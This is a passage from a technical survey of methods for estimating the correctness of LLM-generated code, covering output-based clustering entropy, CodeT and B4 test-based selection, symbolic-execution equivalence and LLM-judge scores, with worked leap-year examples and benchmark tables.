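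In the leap-year example, the correct cluster is 0.25 away from each of the others, because each differs from it on one year of four. The two wrong clusters are 0.5 apart. SDE gives the whole task one value, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.075. DSDE depends on which program the user receives. It is 0.10 for a correct program, 0.20 for one that omits the 400-year rule, and 0.30 for one that checks only divisibility by 4.

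Distance can distinguish tasks that have the same entropy, as two LiveCodeBench examples show. On each task, ten programs from a model split eight to two, so the entropy is the same. In the digit-replacement task described earlier, the two clusters differ on only one of ten inputs, and that input is invalid. Their distance is 0.1 and DSDE is 0.02, so measuring how much the clusters differ greatly reduced the harm from a false split. In the second task, which simulates pouring water between a glass and a mug, both clusters are wrong and they differ on every input. Their distance is 1 and DSDE is 0.8.

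The same property can hide a rare but real error, such as the missing 400-year rule, which barely registers on random test years.

The crash costs create an odd jump in distance when two programs differ on a single input. Suppose two programs crash with the same error on nine of ten inputs. If they return the same value on the tenth, they share a cluster and the distance between them is 0. If they return different values, the distance is (9 × 0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.64, because the nine identical crashes now count as well. In practice the exact costs mattered little, since fitting them separately for each model changed the AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

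### Two names for nearly the same score

If every differing outcome counts as 1 and identical crashes count as 0, SDE is half the incoherence of the sampled programs. Two programs drawn from the pool, with repeats allowed, come from different clusters *i* and *j*, in either order, with probability 2*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, and they differ on a random test input with probability *d*ᵢⱼ. Multiplying these probabilities and adding over all pairs of clusters gives the incoherence, which is 2 × SDE. For the leap-year samples, this is 2 × 0.075 = 0.15, as before. SDE therefore equals the guaranteed lower bound on the error. DSDE, averaged over every sample that the user might have received, equals the incoherence.

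The taxonomy obscures this connection by listing DiffTrust as a yes-or-no measure that compares one dominant behaviour with the rest. Incoherence, as Valentin and colleagues define it, was already a graded score over all pairs of programs. Both programs in a pair are drawn at random, and a pair that differs on a tenth of the inputs contributes a tenth as much as a pair that always differs.

Multiplying a score by two does not change how it ranks tasks, so SDE and incoherence should have nearly the same AUROC. The reported results on LiveCodeBench are far apart:

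| Model | SDE | DSDE | DiffTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 |

The known differences between the methods look too small to explain these gaps. The crash penalties had little effect on DSDE. DiffTrust used 1,000 inputs and SDE used ten, but in a smaller experiment the number of inputs made no measurable difference to DSDE. DiffTrust also compares only one random pair of programs on each input, which adds noise, but with 1,000 inputs and a true incoherence of 0.15, the typical error from this is only about 0.01.

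The appendix describes the baseline as an incoherence-based measure of disagreement but doesn't explain how the researchers adapted it. They may have used the average disagreement or only recorded whether any disagreement occurred. With 1,000 inputs, some of them invalid, most tasks might show at least one disagreement, and a yes-or-no score would then rank them poorly. The appendix also doesn't explain how the baseline treated crashes, or how a tool that Valentin and colleagues built for Python functions handled contest programs that read typed input. Any of these details could affect the baseline's results, and the gap remains unexplained.

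Other baseline figures are also reason for caution. HonestCoder has the same AUROC for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the whole benchmark and at each of three difficulty levels, although GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 31 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini solved 49 per cent. Entropy over clusters from a language-model judge scored 0.607 for GPT-4o-mini, while Bouchard and colleagues obtained more than 0.8 with the same kind of score, model and benchmark. They sampled at a higher temperature and may have used a better judge, but that may not explain such a large difference. These comparisons are therefore poor evidence that SDE improves on incoherence.

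The earlier test of time limits offers a cleaner comparison because it appears to apply three scores to the same runs. For GPT-4o-mini, a score labelled only "SE", probably plain entropy over the behaviour clusters, had almost the same AUROC as SDE, so graded distance barely improved predictions of whether a program would pass. Focusing on the program shown to the user improved them slightly. Distance helped more in predicting the share of tests a program would pass, where the correlation was −0.543 for entropy, −0.589 for SDE and −0.624 for DSDE.

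DSDE worked less well on some other sets of tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was 0.75 on MBPP and between 0.75 and 0.80 on the three languages of HumanEval-X. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on LiveCodeBench, it scored slightly lower than SDE, at 0.769 against 0.778. The researchers suggest that the first sample sometimes differs from what the model usually writes. Part of DSDE's success on LiveCodeBench comes from separating easy tasks from hard ones. On the medium-difficulty tasks alone, its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.752.

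### Graphs of agreement

Ren and colleagues argue that averaging over all pairs loses the pattern of agreement. Suppose one model's programs form two clusters, split eight to two, that differ on every input, while another's are split five to five and the clusters differ on 64 per cent of inputs. The incoherence is 0.32 in both cases, although only the first model has a clear majority behaviour.

Their method, Code-MUE, treats the programs as points in a graph and the strength of each link as the share of inputs on which two programs agree. It works as follows:

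1. Draw *N* programs at temperature 1. The main experiments use 100.
2. Prepare up to 20 inputs, about half of them boundary values such as 0 or an empty list, and half typical inputs written by a language model.
3. Run every program on every input, with a limit of five seconds per run.
4. Fill an *N* × *N* table *W*, where *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which programs *i* and *j* have the same outcome.
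5. Divide the table by *N*, find its eigenvalues λ, and compute −Σ λ ln λ, the von Neumann entropy. Dividing by ln *N* puts the score between 0 and 1.

This is the entropy that Nikitin and colleagues used for natural language. The eigenvalues act like the masses of separate behaviours. If programs in different clusters never agree on any input, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the cluster masses and the score equals the ordinary entropy over clusters. Partial agreement between clusters lowers the score. The leap-year samples have eigenvalues of about 0.86, 0.11 and 0.04, which give a score of 0.49 nats, compared with 0.90 for the entropy over clusters.

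This entropy makes sense only if no eigenvalue is negative. Exact matching of outputs guarantees this, because the programs fall into separate groups on each input, and averaging these groupings over inputs cannot produce a negative eigenvalue. Scores from an entailment model come with no such guarantee. Nikitin and colleagues turn them into a graph and apply a heat kernel, which spreads similarity along the links as heat would spread through a network. This adds a setting, which Code-MUE avoids, for how far the similarity spreads. If it is too high, all answers look alike and the entropy falls to nearly zero.

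Code-MUE also has special rules for crashes. Two programs that raise the same type of error agree completely on that input, whereas SDE can assign them a disagreement of 0.6. Two different programs that both run out of time count as disagreeing, and a program with a syntax error agrees with no other. On one HumanEval task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs that counted *n*-digit numbers by checking every one. The method was logically correct but far too slow for large *n*, and the timeouts produced a high uncertainty score even though the programs were alike. Ren and colleagues defend the timeout rule as a safe choice, since code that cannot finish is of little use.

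They tested eight models on four kinds of task. The table shows the range of results over the models.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with pass@1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Completing functions | −0.70 to −0.99 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| MBPP (200 tasks) | Writing short programs | −0.73 to −0.87 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| CodeNet (200 tasks) | Translating between languages | −0.70 to −0.97 | 0.66 to 0.91 |
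| QuixBugs (40 tasks) | Repairing programs | −0.50 to −0.98 | 0.54 to 0.82 |

Code-MUE had the highest AUROC in 26 of 32 model-benchmark pairs. Ren and colleagues compared it with text similarity, embeddings, variation in program length and token probabilities, but not with entropy over behaviour clusters, incoherence or any other score based on running the programs. Their results strongly support comparing behaviour instead of text, but they don't show that the eigenvalues improve on a simpler calculation from the same outputs.

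The two measures of success also need careful reading. Ren and colleagues define pass@1 as a yes-or-no result for each task, but they more likely used the share of the hundred samples that passed, because a correlation of −0.987 with a yes-or-no result would require almost identical scores on all the tasks that pass. That share is necessarily linked to disagreement, since a hundred programs cannot all behave alike if 60 pass and 40 fail. The AUROC measures how well the score identifies tasks that at least one sample solves. A task with 99 wrong programs and one right one counts as solved, so that label is little help in deciding whether a user should trust the answer.

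Code-MUE appears to need more samples than SDE. Its AUROC was 0.635 with 5 programs, 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100. Some of this improvement may come from a change in which tasks count as solved, since a larger set is more likely to contain a passing program. Generating 100 programs took most of the 55 seconds per task, and running them took less than a tenth of a second.

### When the scores rank tasks differently

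The choice of score matters most when some pairs of clusters differ on a much larger share of inputs than others, or when a task has many rare behaviours. Three invented tasks have ten samples each, and within each task, every pair of clusters differs on the same share of inputs.

| Task | Cluster sizes | Inputs on which clusters differ | Largest mass | Entropy | Incoherence | Von Neumann entropy |
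|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B | 8, 2 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| C | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

Task A is the most uncertain by largest mass, task C by both kinds of entropy, and task B by incoherence. Each of the four scores ranks the tasks in a different order.

Suppose the largest cluster is correct in tasks B and C, and one of the two clusters is correct in task A. A random program is wrong on at least one input with probability 0.5 in task A, 0.3 in C and 0.2 in B, and largest mass gives the same order. A random output is wrong with probability 0.2 in task B, 0.15 in C and 0.05 in A, and incoherence gives that order. Entropy matches neither order because it gives extra weight to the number of rare behaviours in task C.

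Largest mass is therefore the more natural score when one wrong output makes a program unacceptable, as in a benchmark or a shared library. Incoherence suits a user who will run the program on ordinary inputs and can tolerate an occasional error, and DSDE adapts it to the particular program the user received. When each task has only two behaviours, and the two differ equally often in every task, all the scores in the table rank the tasks in the same order. This may be why entropy and SDE performed almost identically on LiveCodeBench.

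## What do generated tests with expected answers add?

The scores described so far compare programs only with one another, so they don't show which programs are right when their outputs differ. A test with an expected answer specifies the output that a correct program should return for a given input. For example, the Python line `assert is_leap(2000) == True` raises an error if the two values differ.

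The expected answer in a model-written test is the model's prediction and may be wrong. It can still contain information that the model's programs lack. For example, many texts mention that 2000 was a leap year, so a model may predict that correctly but omit the 400-year rule from a function that checks for leap years.

### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, combined agreement among programs with agreement between programs and tests. Their aim was to choose one program out of many, in five steps:

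1. Sample programs from the model.
2. Give the same model the task description and the start of an `assert` line, so that it writes tests. The prompt contains none of the sampled programs.
3. Run every program on every test and record whether it passes.
4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Multiply the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and return any program from the group with the highest score.

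The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. It is based on RANSAC, which fits a curve to noisy data by looking for the candidate that most data points support.

Suppose the model writes five tests for the leap-year task, one of them mistaken:

| Samples | 2023 is F | 2024 is T | 1900 is F | 2000 is T | 2000 is F (mistaken) | Score |
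|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| 7 to 9 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 10 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The two tests for 2000 contradict each other, so the first two groups pass four tests each. The correct programs win only because there are more of them.

Grouping programs by which tests they pass is coarser than grouping them by their output vectors. If a test expects 5, a program that returns 7 and one that returns 9 both fail, so they stay in the same group unless another test separates them.

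In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing more tests stronger evidence than having more programs that behave alike. They drew 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that three versions of Codex, ordered from weakest to strongest, solved.

| How the program is chosen | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
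|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.5 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Largest cluster by outputs | 39.6 | 41.6 | 55.1 |
| Most tests passed | 29.9 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| CodeT | 44.5 | 50.2 | 65.8 |

The second row uses the same test inputs but ignores the expected answers, so the answers added 5 to 11 percentage points, with the largest gain for the strongest model. Counting passed tests alone did worse than greedy decoding for the two weaker models, whose tests were less reliable. Better tests helped weak models much more. For example, InCoder, a small open model, solved 34.4 per cent of MBPP with its own tests and 50.3 per cent with tests from code-davinci-002. On the hardest contest problems in APPS, the solve rate rose only from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent.

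In one HumanEval task, programs must check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 of the generated tests. A second group, which wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, had 30 programs and passed 226. The correct group still ranked higher because it had more programs.

### From choosing a program to measuring confidence

An uncertainty score has to be comparable between tasks, but raw CodeT scores are not, because they grow with the number of programs and tests. This doesn't matter when choosing a program, which only requires ranking the groups within one task.

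One remedy is to divide each score by the sum over all groups. For the leap-year samples this gives 24/39, or 0.62, close to the cluster mass of 0.6. But the division discards how well the programs did on the tests. Suppose all ten programs for one task pass 20 of 20 tests, and all ten for another pass the same 2 of 20. The raw scores are 200 and 20, but both normalised scores are 1. The second task therefore looks as certain as the first, even though its programs fail 18 of the 20 tests.

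Dividing by the number of program–test pairs keeps that information. The result is the cluster mass times the share of tests passed, which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the correct leap-year group. This score is not the probability that the group is correct. If two of the five tests contradicted each other, the score could not exceed 0.8 even if all ten programs were right. A very different group, with a mass of 0.96 and a pass share of 0.5, would also score 0.48. Someone who needs a confidence score would do better to keep the two numbers separate and check how each relates to correctness on tasks with known answers.

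### When passing an unreliable test is evidence

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, asked how one should choose a program when both the programs and the tests may be wrong. Their analysis rests on three assumptions:

- All correct programs pass the same tests, and those tests are the correct ones.
- The correctness of each program and each test is independent of all the others.
- Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether each of the two is correct.

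A correct program then passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability θ₁ and a wrong test with probability θ₀. The share of programs that are correct is θₓ, and the share of tests that are correct is θ_y. Chen, Hong and colleagues set θₓ = 0.2, θ_y = 0.3, θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₀ = 0.1 in their simulations, based on measurements of the open model CodeGen on HumanEval.

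With these values, a correct program passes a random test with probability 0.3. A wrong one passes with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a program is correct after it passes one test is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.19) = 0.28,

up from 0.2. A pass is evidence here even though 70 per cent of the tests are wrong, because wrong programs seldom match a wrong answer by accident. In general a pass is evidence only if θ_y(1 − θ₁) is greater than (1 − θ_y)θ₀. If θ₀ rises to about 0.26 in this example, a pass reveals nothing, and beyond that point it counts against the program.

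The same model predicts when simpler rules fail. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as correct tests accumulate, but less reliable as wrong programs accumulate, because one of them is then more likely to pass many tests by luck. CodeT improves with more programs if correct ones are common enough, but its error probability tends to 1 if they are too rare.

For each group, B4 assumes that its programs and the tests they pass are the correct ones, then computes the probability of the whole pass–fail table under that assumption. Since the four probabilities are unknown, B4 averages over prior distributions for them, which makes the score a product of four beta functions. Chen, Hong and colleagues tested it on problems where some but not all of the sampled programs were right. The table shows how often each rule chose a correct program, in per cent.

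| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| APPS competition problems, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

Expected answers helped most on the contest problems, where the largest group of programs was right less often than a program picked at random. A confidence score based on that group's size would have been badly misleading. Counting programs was enough where most of them were right.

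B4's score makes a poor confidence value, even though it looks like a probability. With both of its adjustable settings at 10, as in a worked example by Chen, Hong and colleagues, the correct leap-year group gets more than 0.9999 of the total score. If the groups are reversed, so that six programs omit the 400-year rule and three are right, the wrong group gets more than 0.9999. This happens because of the third assumption. If the smaller group were right, all six programs in the larger one would have passed a wrong test, and the formula multiplies the probabilities as if these were six separate coincidences, although all six programs make the same mistake. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that similar wrong programs may break the assumption.

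*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) shows another gap between a group's score and the chance that one of its programs is correct. In a constructed case with four programs and two tests, B4 uses the most probable overall explanation and picks a program with a 27 per cent chance of being correct, although two others have a 36 per cent chance each. The difference rarely matters in practice. At B4's default settings, computing each program's probability exactly changed none of 2,421 choices in one archive and none of 4,035 in another. If B4 chooses badly at those settings, it needs better priors or better tests.

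### How often the expected answers are right

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) measured how often models write correct expected answers. It kept only inputs on which every available accepted solution ran and returned the same output, then checked whether the model had predicted that output. On 142 development tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right for 44 per cent of the inputs and Qwen3.5-9B for 59 per cent. On 114 tasks from another source, they were right for 28 and 50 per cent. At most 12 per cent of the test suites had every answer confirmed. Both models are small, and larger ones probably do better, but a single wrong answer is enough to make a correct program fail.

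Generated inputs are wrong much less often than expected outputs. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual inspection of the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks. Bad inputs accounted for 0 to 20 per cent of these tests, depending on the benchmark, and wrong expected outputs for the rest. Clustering programs only by the outputs they produce therefore discards the expected outputs, the part of a test that is most often wrong.

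Some methods try to get better expected answers by running code. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's output by a weighted vote between generated programs, which a computer runs, and generated pseudocode, which a language model works through step by step. If the vote used only programs from the model under examination, the expected answer would be the output of the largest cluster on that input, and passing the test would add no information beyond cluster mass. The pseudocode helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the programs' errors.

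*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement rule in reverse, to discard invalid tests. On the leap-year task, this would remove the mistaken test for 2000, but if most of the programs omitted the 400-year rule, it would remove the correct test instead. *ExeCRE* (2026) estimates each program's error rate without expected answers, based on how consistently the program's outputs match those of the others. It uses a statistical model first developed for human annotators who disagree.

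### When tests and programs share a misreading

An expected answer is most useful if its errors are independent of the program's errors. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's leap-year programs are correct and the rest omit the 400-year rule. The model can make the same mistake when it writes a test for the year 2000. If it writes the test independently of the program and applies the rule at the same 60 per cent rate, a correct program passes 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent. If the test is based on the program's interpretation of the task, every program passes, whether or not it is correct.

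| Where the test's answer comes from | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Probability correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent reading | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| The program's own reading, half the time | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| The program's own reading, always | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

In the last row, every test passes but the probability doesn't change, so the passes provide no evidence. Adding tests of the same kind would not help. Even if the tests are independent of the program, they may depend on one another. Five passes on years divisible by 400 would raise the probability to 0.92 if each test came from a fresh reading, but only to 0.69 if all five came from the same reading.

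In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25 per cent of these faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

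The researchers selected subtle faults, so tests would detect a larger share of the faults in an ordinary set of programs. For subtle faults, though, passing the tests is weak evidence of correctness. Even if correct programs always passed, passing would multiply the odds of correctness by only 1/0.75, or 1.33, and by 1.16 if the model had seen the code before writing the tests. CodeT's prompt doesn't show the model the code, but errors in the code and tests are still not independent, because the same model writes both with the same understanding of the task.

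Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw the effects of this in CodeT's errors. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 generated a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. They attributed a fifth of these cases to issues such as vague descriptions and missed special cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. In one case, the task was to add the "first index value" and "last index value" of a list. The top-ranked programs added everything from the first value to the last, and many generated tests matched their output.

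*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expected answer can pass on faulty code and still count towards the code's coverage. Coverage therefore does not reveal wrong expected answers.

### Pass rates as an uncertainty score

The simplest confidence score based on generated tests is the share of tests that a single program passes. *Code Is More Than Text* uses this score as its functional signal, with ten tests per task. Averaged over four benchmarks, the score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.76 for the five models, 0.035 to 0.095 higher than the best method that compared the texts of ten samples. It also took 3.1 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.1.

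These results are clearest for MBPP, where the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78. On HumanEval it ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, but the strongest model got only about eight problems wrong. For some APPS problems, the paper describes a test format with an input but no expected output, so it is unclear what counted as a pass. The paper also did not compare pass rates with clustering by outputs.

Zhou and colleagues compared two rules for abstaining, using 64 programs and 64 generated tests per task. One rule used the tests to estimate the chance that three random samples would all be wrong, and abstained if it exceeded 20 per cent. The other used cluster mass, and abstained if no behaviour cluster was large enough. With unfiltered tests, cluster mass had higher precision for all four models on both HumanEval and MBPP, by 17 percentage points on average. It also had higher F1 in six of the eight model-benchmark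 pairs.

The pass-rate rule was little better than refusing every task. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, 39 per cent of its abstentions were justified, compared with about 36 per cent if it had refused every task. The comparison favours clustering, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the clustering threshold on tasks with known answers but did not tune the pass-rate rule. The pass-rate rule probably required a program to pass every test. If each expected answer is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 64 answers are right in only about one in 850 tasks, so correct programs would almost always fail at least one test.

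A score based on the share of tests passed tolerates a few wrong expected answers, which may explain why it did well in one study and the stricter rule did badly in the other. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, also found that rules giving credit for partial agreement consistently beat rules requiring complete agreement when choosing among programs from seven open models. On the leap-year task, no program passes all five tests, so the strict rule gives every program 0, while the share passed is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three groups.

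Menet and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a model's tests agree with its programs. They call a model code-test calibrated if the cluster mass of each program's behaviour equals the probability that the program passes a whole test suite drawn from the model. For such a model, cluster mass and the strict pass rate would be interchangeable as estimates of correctness. Current models did not meet this condition in their experiments, so the two estimates can rank the same programs differently.

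## Can equivalence be established without running the programs?

Running programs requires test inputs, a safe environment and everything the code depends on, which may include a private database. Even then, the tests may miss a rare difference, such as one program omitting the 400-year rule for leap years. Symbolic tools and language models can compare the programs' code without running it.

### Running a program on symbols

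Symbolic execution replaces a program's input with a symbol that stands for any possible value. At each branch, the tool follows both directions and records the condition for each. The conditions along one path through the program make up its path condition, and the path ends with a formula for the result. To compare two programs, the tool takes a path from each and uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies both path conditions but produces different results.

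In the leap-year example, let *y* be the year. The full rule, written as nested conditions, has four paths, and the program without the 400-year rule has three:

| Program | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 400 divides *y* | T |
| Full rule | 100 divides *y*, but 400 does not | F |
| Full rule | 4 divides *y*, but 100 does not | T |
| Full rule | 4 does not divide *y* | F |
| No 400-year rule | 100 divides *y* | F |
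| No 400-year rule | 4 divides *y*, but 100 does not | T |
| No 400-year rule | 4 does not divide *y* | F |

These make 12 pairs of paths, and the results differ in six of them. Five of those six pairs are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. The sixth requires a year divisible by both 400 and 100, so the solver can return 2000. Random testing needed to try about 1,200 randomly chosen years for a 95 per cent chance of finding such a year. If all six pairs had been impossible, the tool would have proved the programs equivalent for every whole number, which no finite list of tests can do.

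Most programs have far more paths. A loop that makes one yes-or-no choice per list element has about a million paths for a list of 20 elements, and the list may be longer. Practical tools stop at a fixed depth or time limit, so they often find neither a proof that the programs are equivalent nor an input on which they differ.

The tool also needs a definition of which inputs are valid. A correct leap-year program might build a date with Python's `datetime` library, which supports only the years 1 to 9999. It would crash on year 0, while the full rule returns T. Without a stated range, the solver could return year 0 as a counterexample and cause a false split between two correct programs.

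### When the search runs out of time

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used symbolic execution to group programs before computing entropy. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put each invalid program in a cluster of its own.
2. Run every pair of valid programs symbolically and compare their results on paths with the same condition.
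3. If the tool finds no input on which the two differ, mark them as equivalent.
4. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, mark A and C as equivalent too.
5. Turn each set of equivalent programs into a cluster.

The tool is CrossHair, which works on Python code. Sharma and David allowed it 5 seconds per path and 10 seconds per pair. Five samples make ten pairs, so each task could take up to 100 seconds.

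This algorithm counts two programs as equivalent if CrossHair finds no counterexample in time, even if it has not proved them equivalent. A timeout can therefore cause a false merge.

Step 4 can spread that error. Suppose sample 6 of the leap-year programs is so hard to analyse that CrossHair cannot decide any pair containing it. The algorithm then marks sample 6 as equivalent to samples 1, 7 and 10, and step 4 merges all ten programs, even though CrossHair has already found years on which samples 1, 7 and 10 differ. The entropy falls from 0.90 nats to 0. Timeouts are more likely on complex programs, so the method probably understates uncertainty most on hard tasks.

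Even so, the scores predicted correctness better than the alternatives Sharma and David tried. They sampled five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and measured correctness as the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, the correlation between uncertainty and correctness was −0.56 when they weighted programs by length-normalised probability and −0.51 with equal weights. The correlation stayed near −0.5 on medium and hard problems. For CodeGen-6B, a weaker open model, the correlations on easy problems were −0.24 and −0.31. Grouping programs by natural language inference gave only −0.04 and −0.06.

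A correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test results. The formula may have weakened the correlation, because Sharma and David sum −log *p* over the clusters, where *p* is a cluster's probability, without weighting each term by *p*. With five equally weighted samples, a four-to-one split scores 1.83 nats and a three-to-two split scores 1.43, although the second shows more disagreement. Ordinary entropy gives 0.50 nats for the first and 0.67 for the second.

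Sharma and David also tested abstention, counting an answer as correct if it passed more than 90 per cent of its tests. The length-normalised score led to the right decision for 81.2 per cent of answers and wrongly rejected 17.5 per cent, which leaves about 1.3 per cent wrongly accepted. They report this last figure as 0.01 per cent, but that is probably a fraction printed as a percentage, because 0.01 per cent of the benchmark's 831 problems is less than a tenth of one problem.

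The test data were also easier than real use, because Sharma and David randomly removed wrong answers to balance them with the correct ones. If half of the remaining answers were correct, the score accepted 65 per cent of the correct answers and 2.6 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, about a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong for a model that solves one task in ten.

### Symbolic grouping against execution

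Wei and colleagues compared symbolic grouping with running the programs on test inputs, which Sharma and David did not do. In the experiment described earlier, they kept the entropy formula fixed and grouped programs by entailment, embeddings, CodeBLEU, outputs on generated tests, or the symbolic tool CrossHair. Entropy from CrossHair's groups generally correlated much more weakly with correctness than entropy from output groups, even though CrossHair had up to 30 seconds for each pair of programs.

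Wei and colleagues give two reasons. Without stated limits on the inputs, CrossHair may explore invalid ones, such as a negative array length. It also often runs out of time on complex programs, and the method then declares them equivalent. This makes the model look more certain, so it is the riskier choice for an uncertainty score, although they call it conservative.

The two papers are compatible, since symbolic grouping can beat entailment and still lose to execution. Differences in design may also have favoured symbolic grouping in the earlier study. Sharma and David gave each invalid program its own cluster, so part of their correlation may come from detecting code that could not run. Wei and colleagues considered only programs with valid syntax. They also used newer models, whose programs may be harder to analyse, and averaged correctness over all twelve samples instead of scoring only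 the top-ranked one. Twelve samples make 66 pairs, so if their method also applies transitivity, there are more chances for an undecided pair to merge clusters that should be separate.

### Merging only after a proof

A method could avoid such false merges by grouping programs only when they are proven equivalent. Loops make these proofs difficult because each proof needs a relation between the two programs that holds before every pass through the loop. Language models can now propose such relations. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models to write proofs that software could check. The model splits both programs into matching fragments and states what must hold before and after each pair of fragments. A solver checks these claims, and a separate checker confirms that they fit together.

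One example compares a loop that computes points of the Mandelbrot set with a faster version of it. When asked to explain in ordinary language, Opus 5.5 correctly called the two equivalent, but it claimed that the variables *x* and *y* match at the start of every pass through the outer loop. Wang and colleagues traced a run by hand and found that the values at the second pass were (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other, because the programs reset these variables at different points. That claim would fail in the checked format, where Opus 5.5 found a three-case relation that passed.

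The test set had 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. When the models received no feedback, the checker accepted 56.4 per cent of their proofs overall and between 36 and 94 per cent for individual models. When the models could revise their proofs after failed checks, the overall rate rose to 80 per cent, and the two strongest models exceeded 97 per cent. The checks were necessary because models accepted 27 of 411 claims that a solver had refuted.

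Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, obtained much worse results in a harder setting. They paired programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for integer sequences with equivalent programs found by automated search, which look unlike anything a person would write. Six open-weight models had to prove each pair equivalent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without any feedback. The best model proved 3 of 200 pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none. One-line scripts that call Lean's automatic proof methods proved 21. These results show that a model can write a correct program and still be unable to prove it equivalent to an unfamiliar one. Lin and Chen did not test the strongest current models with feedback, so we can infer little about how those would perform.

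A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether two programs are equivalent, so a clustering method could merge programs after a proof, separate them after a counterexample, and record the other pairs as unknown. It could then report a range of entropies. Suppose a tool decides every pair of leap-year programs except those that include sample 6. The entropy is 0.90 nats if sample 6 joins the other correct programs and 1.17 nats if it forms its own cluster. This range describes the evidence better than the entropy of 0 that comes from counting every undecided pair as equivalent, which puts all the programs in one cluster.

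### A language model as judge

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent needs no solver and works in any programming language the model can read. Bouchard and colleagues built three confidence scores from such judgements. Each starts with a main answer and ten samples:

- Functional equivalence rate is the share of samples that the judge considers equivalent to the main answer.
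- Functional entropy is the entropy over clusters of all eleven programs. Dividing it by ln 11 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
- Functional sets confidence depends only on the number of clusters *k*, and equals (11 − *k*)/10.

The choice of main answer affects the scores differently. The table adds a main answer to the ten leap-year samples and assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

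| Main answer | Equivalence rate | Confidence from entropy | Sets confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| No 400-year rule | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| Divisible by 4 only | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.8 |

Only the equivalence rate drops sharply when the user receives a wrong program. The other two mainly describe the task.

Bouchard and colleagues limit the number of judgements by comparing each sample with only one member of each cluster, as Kuhn and colleagues did with sentences. With the full rule as the main answer and the samples in their usual order, this takes 13 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 55.

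These scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 model-language pairs. The table shows the range across five models. It also includes P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
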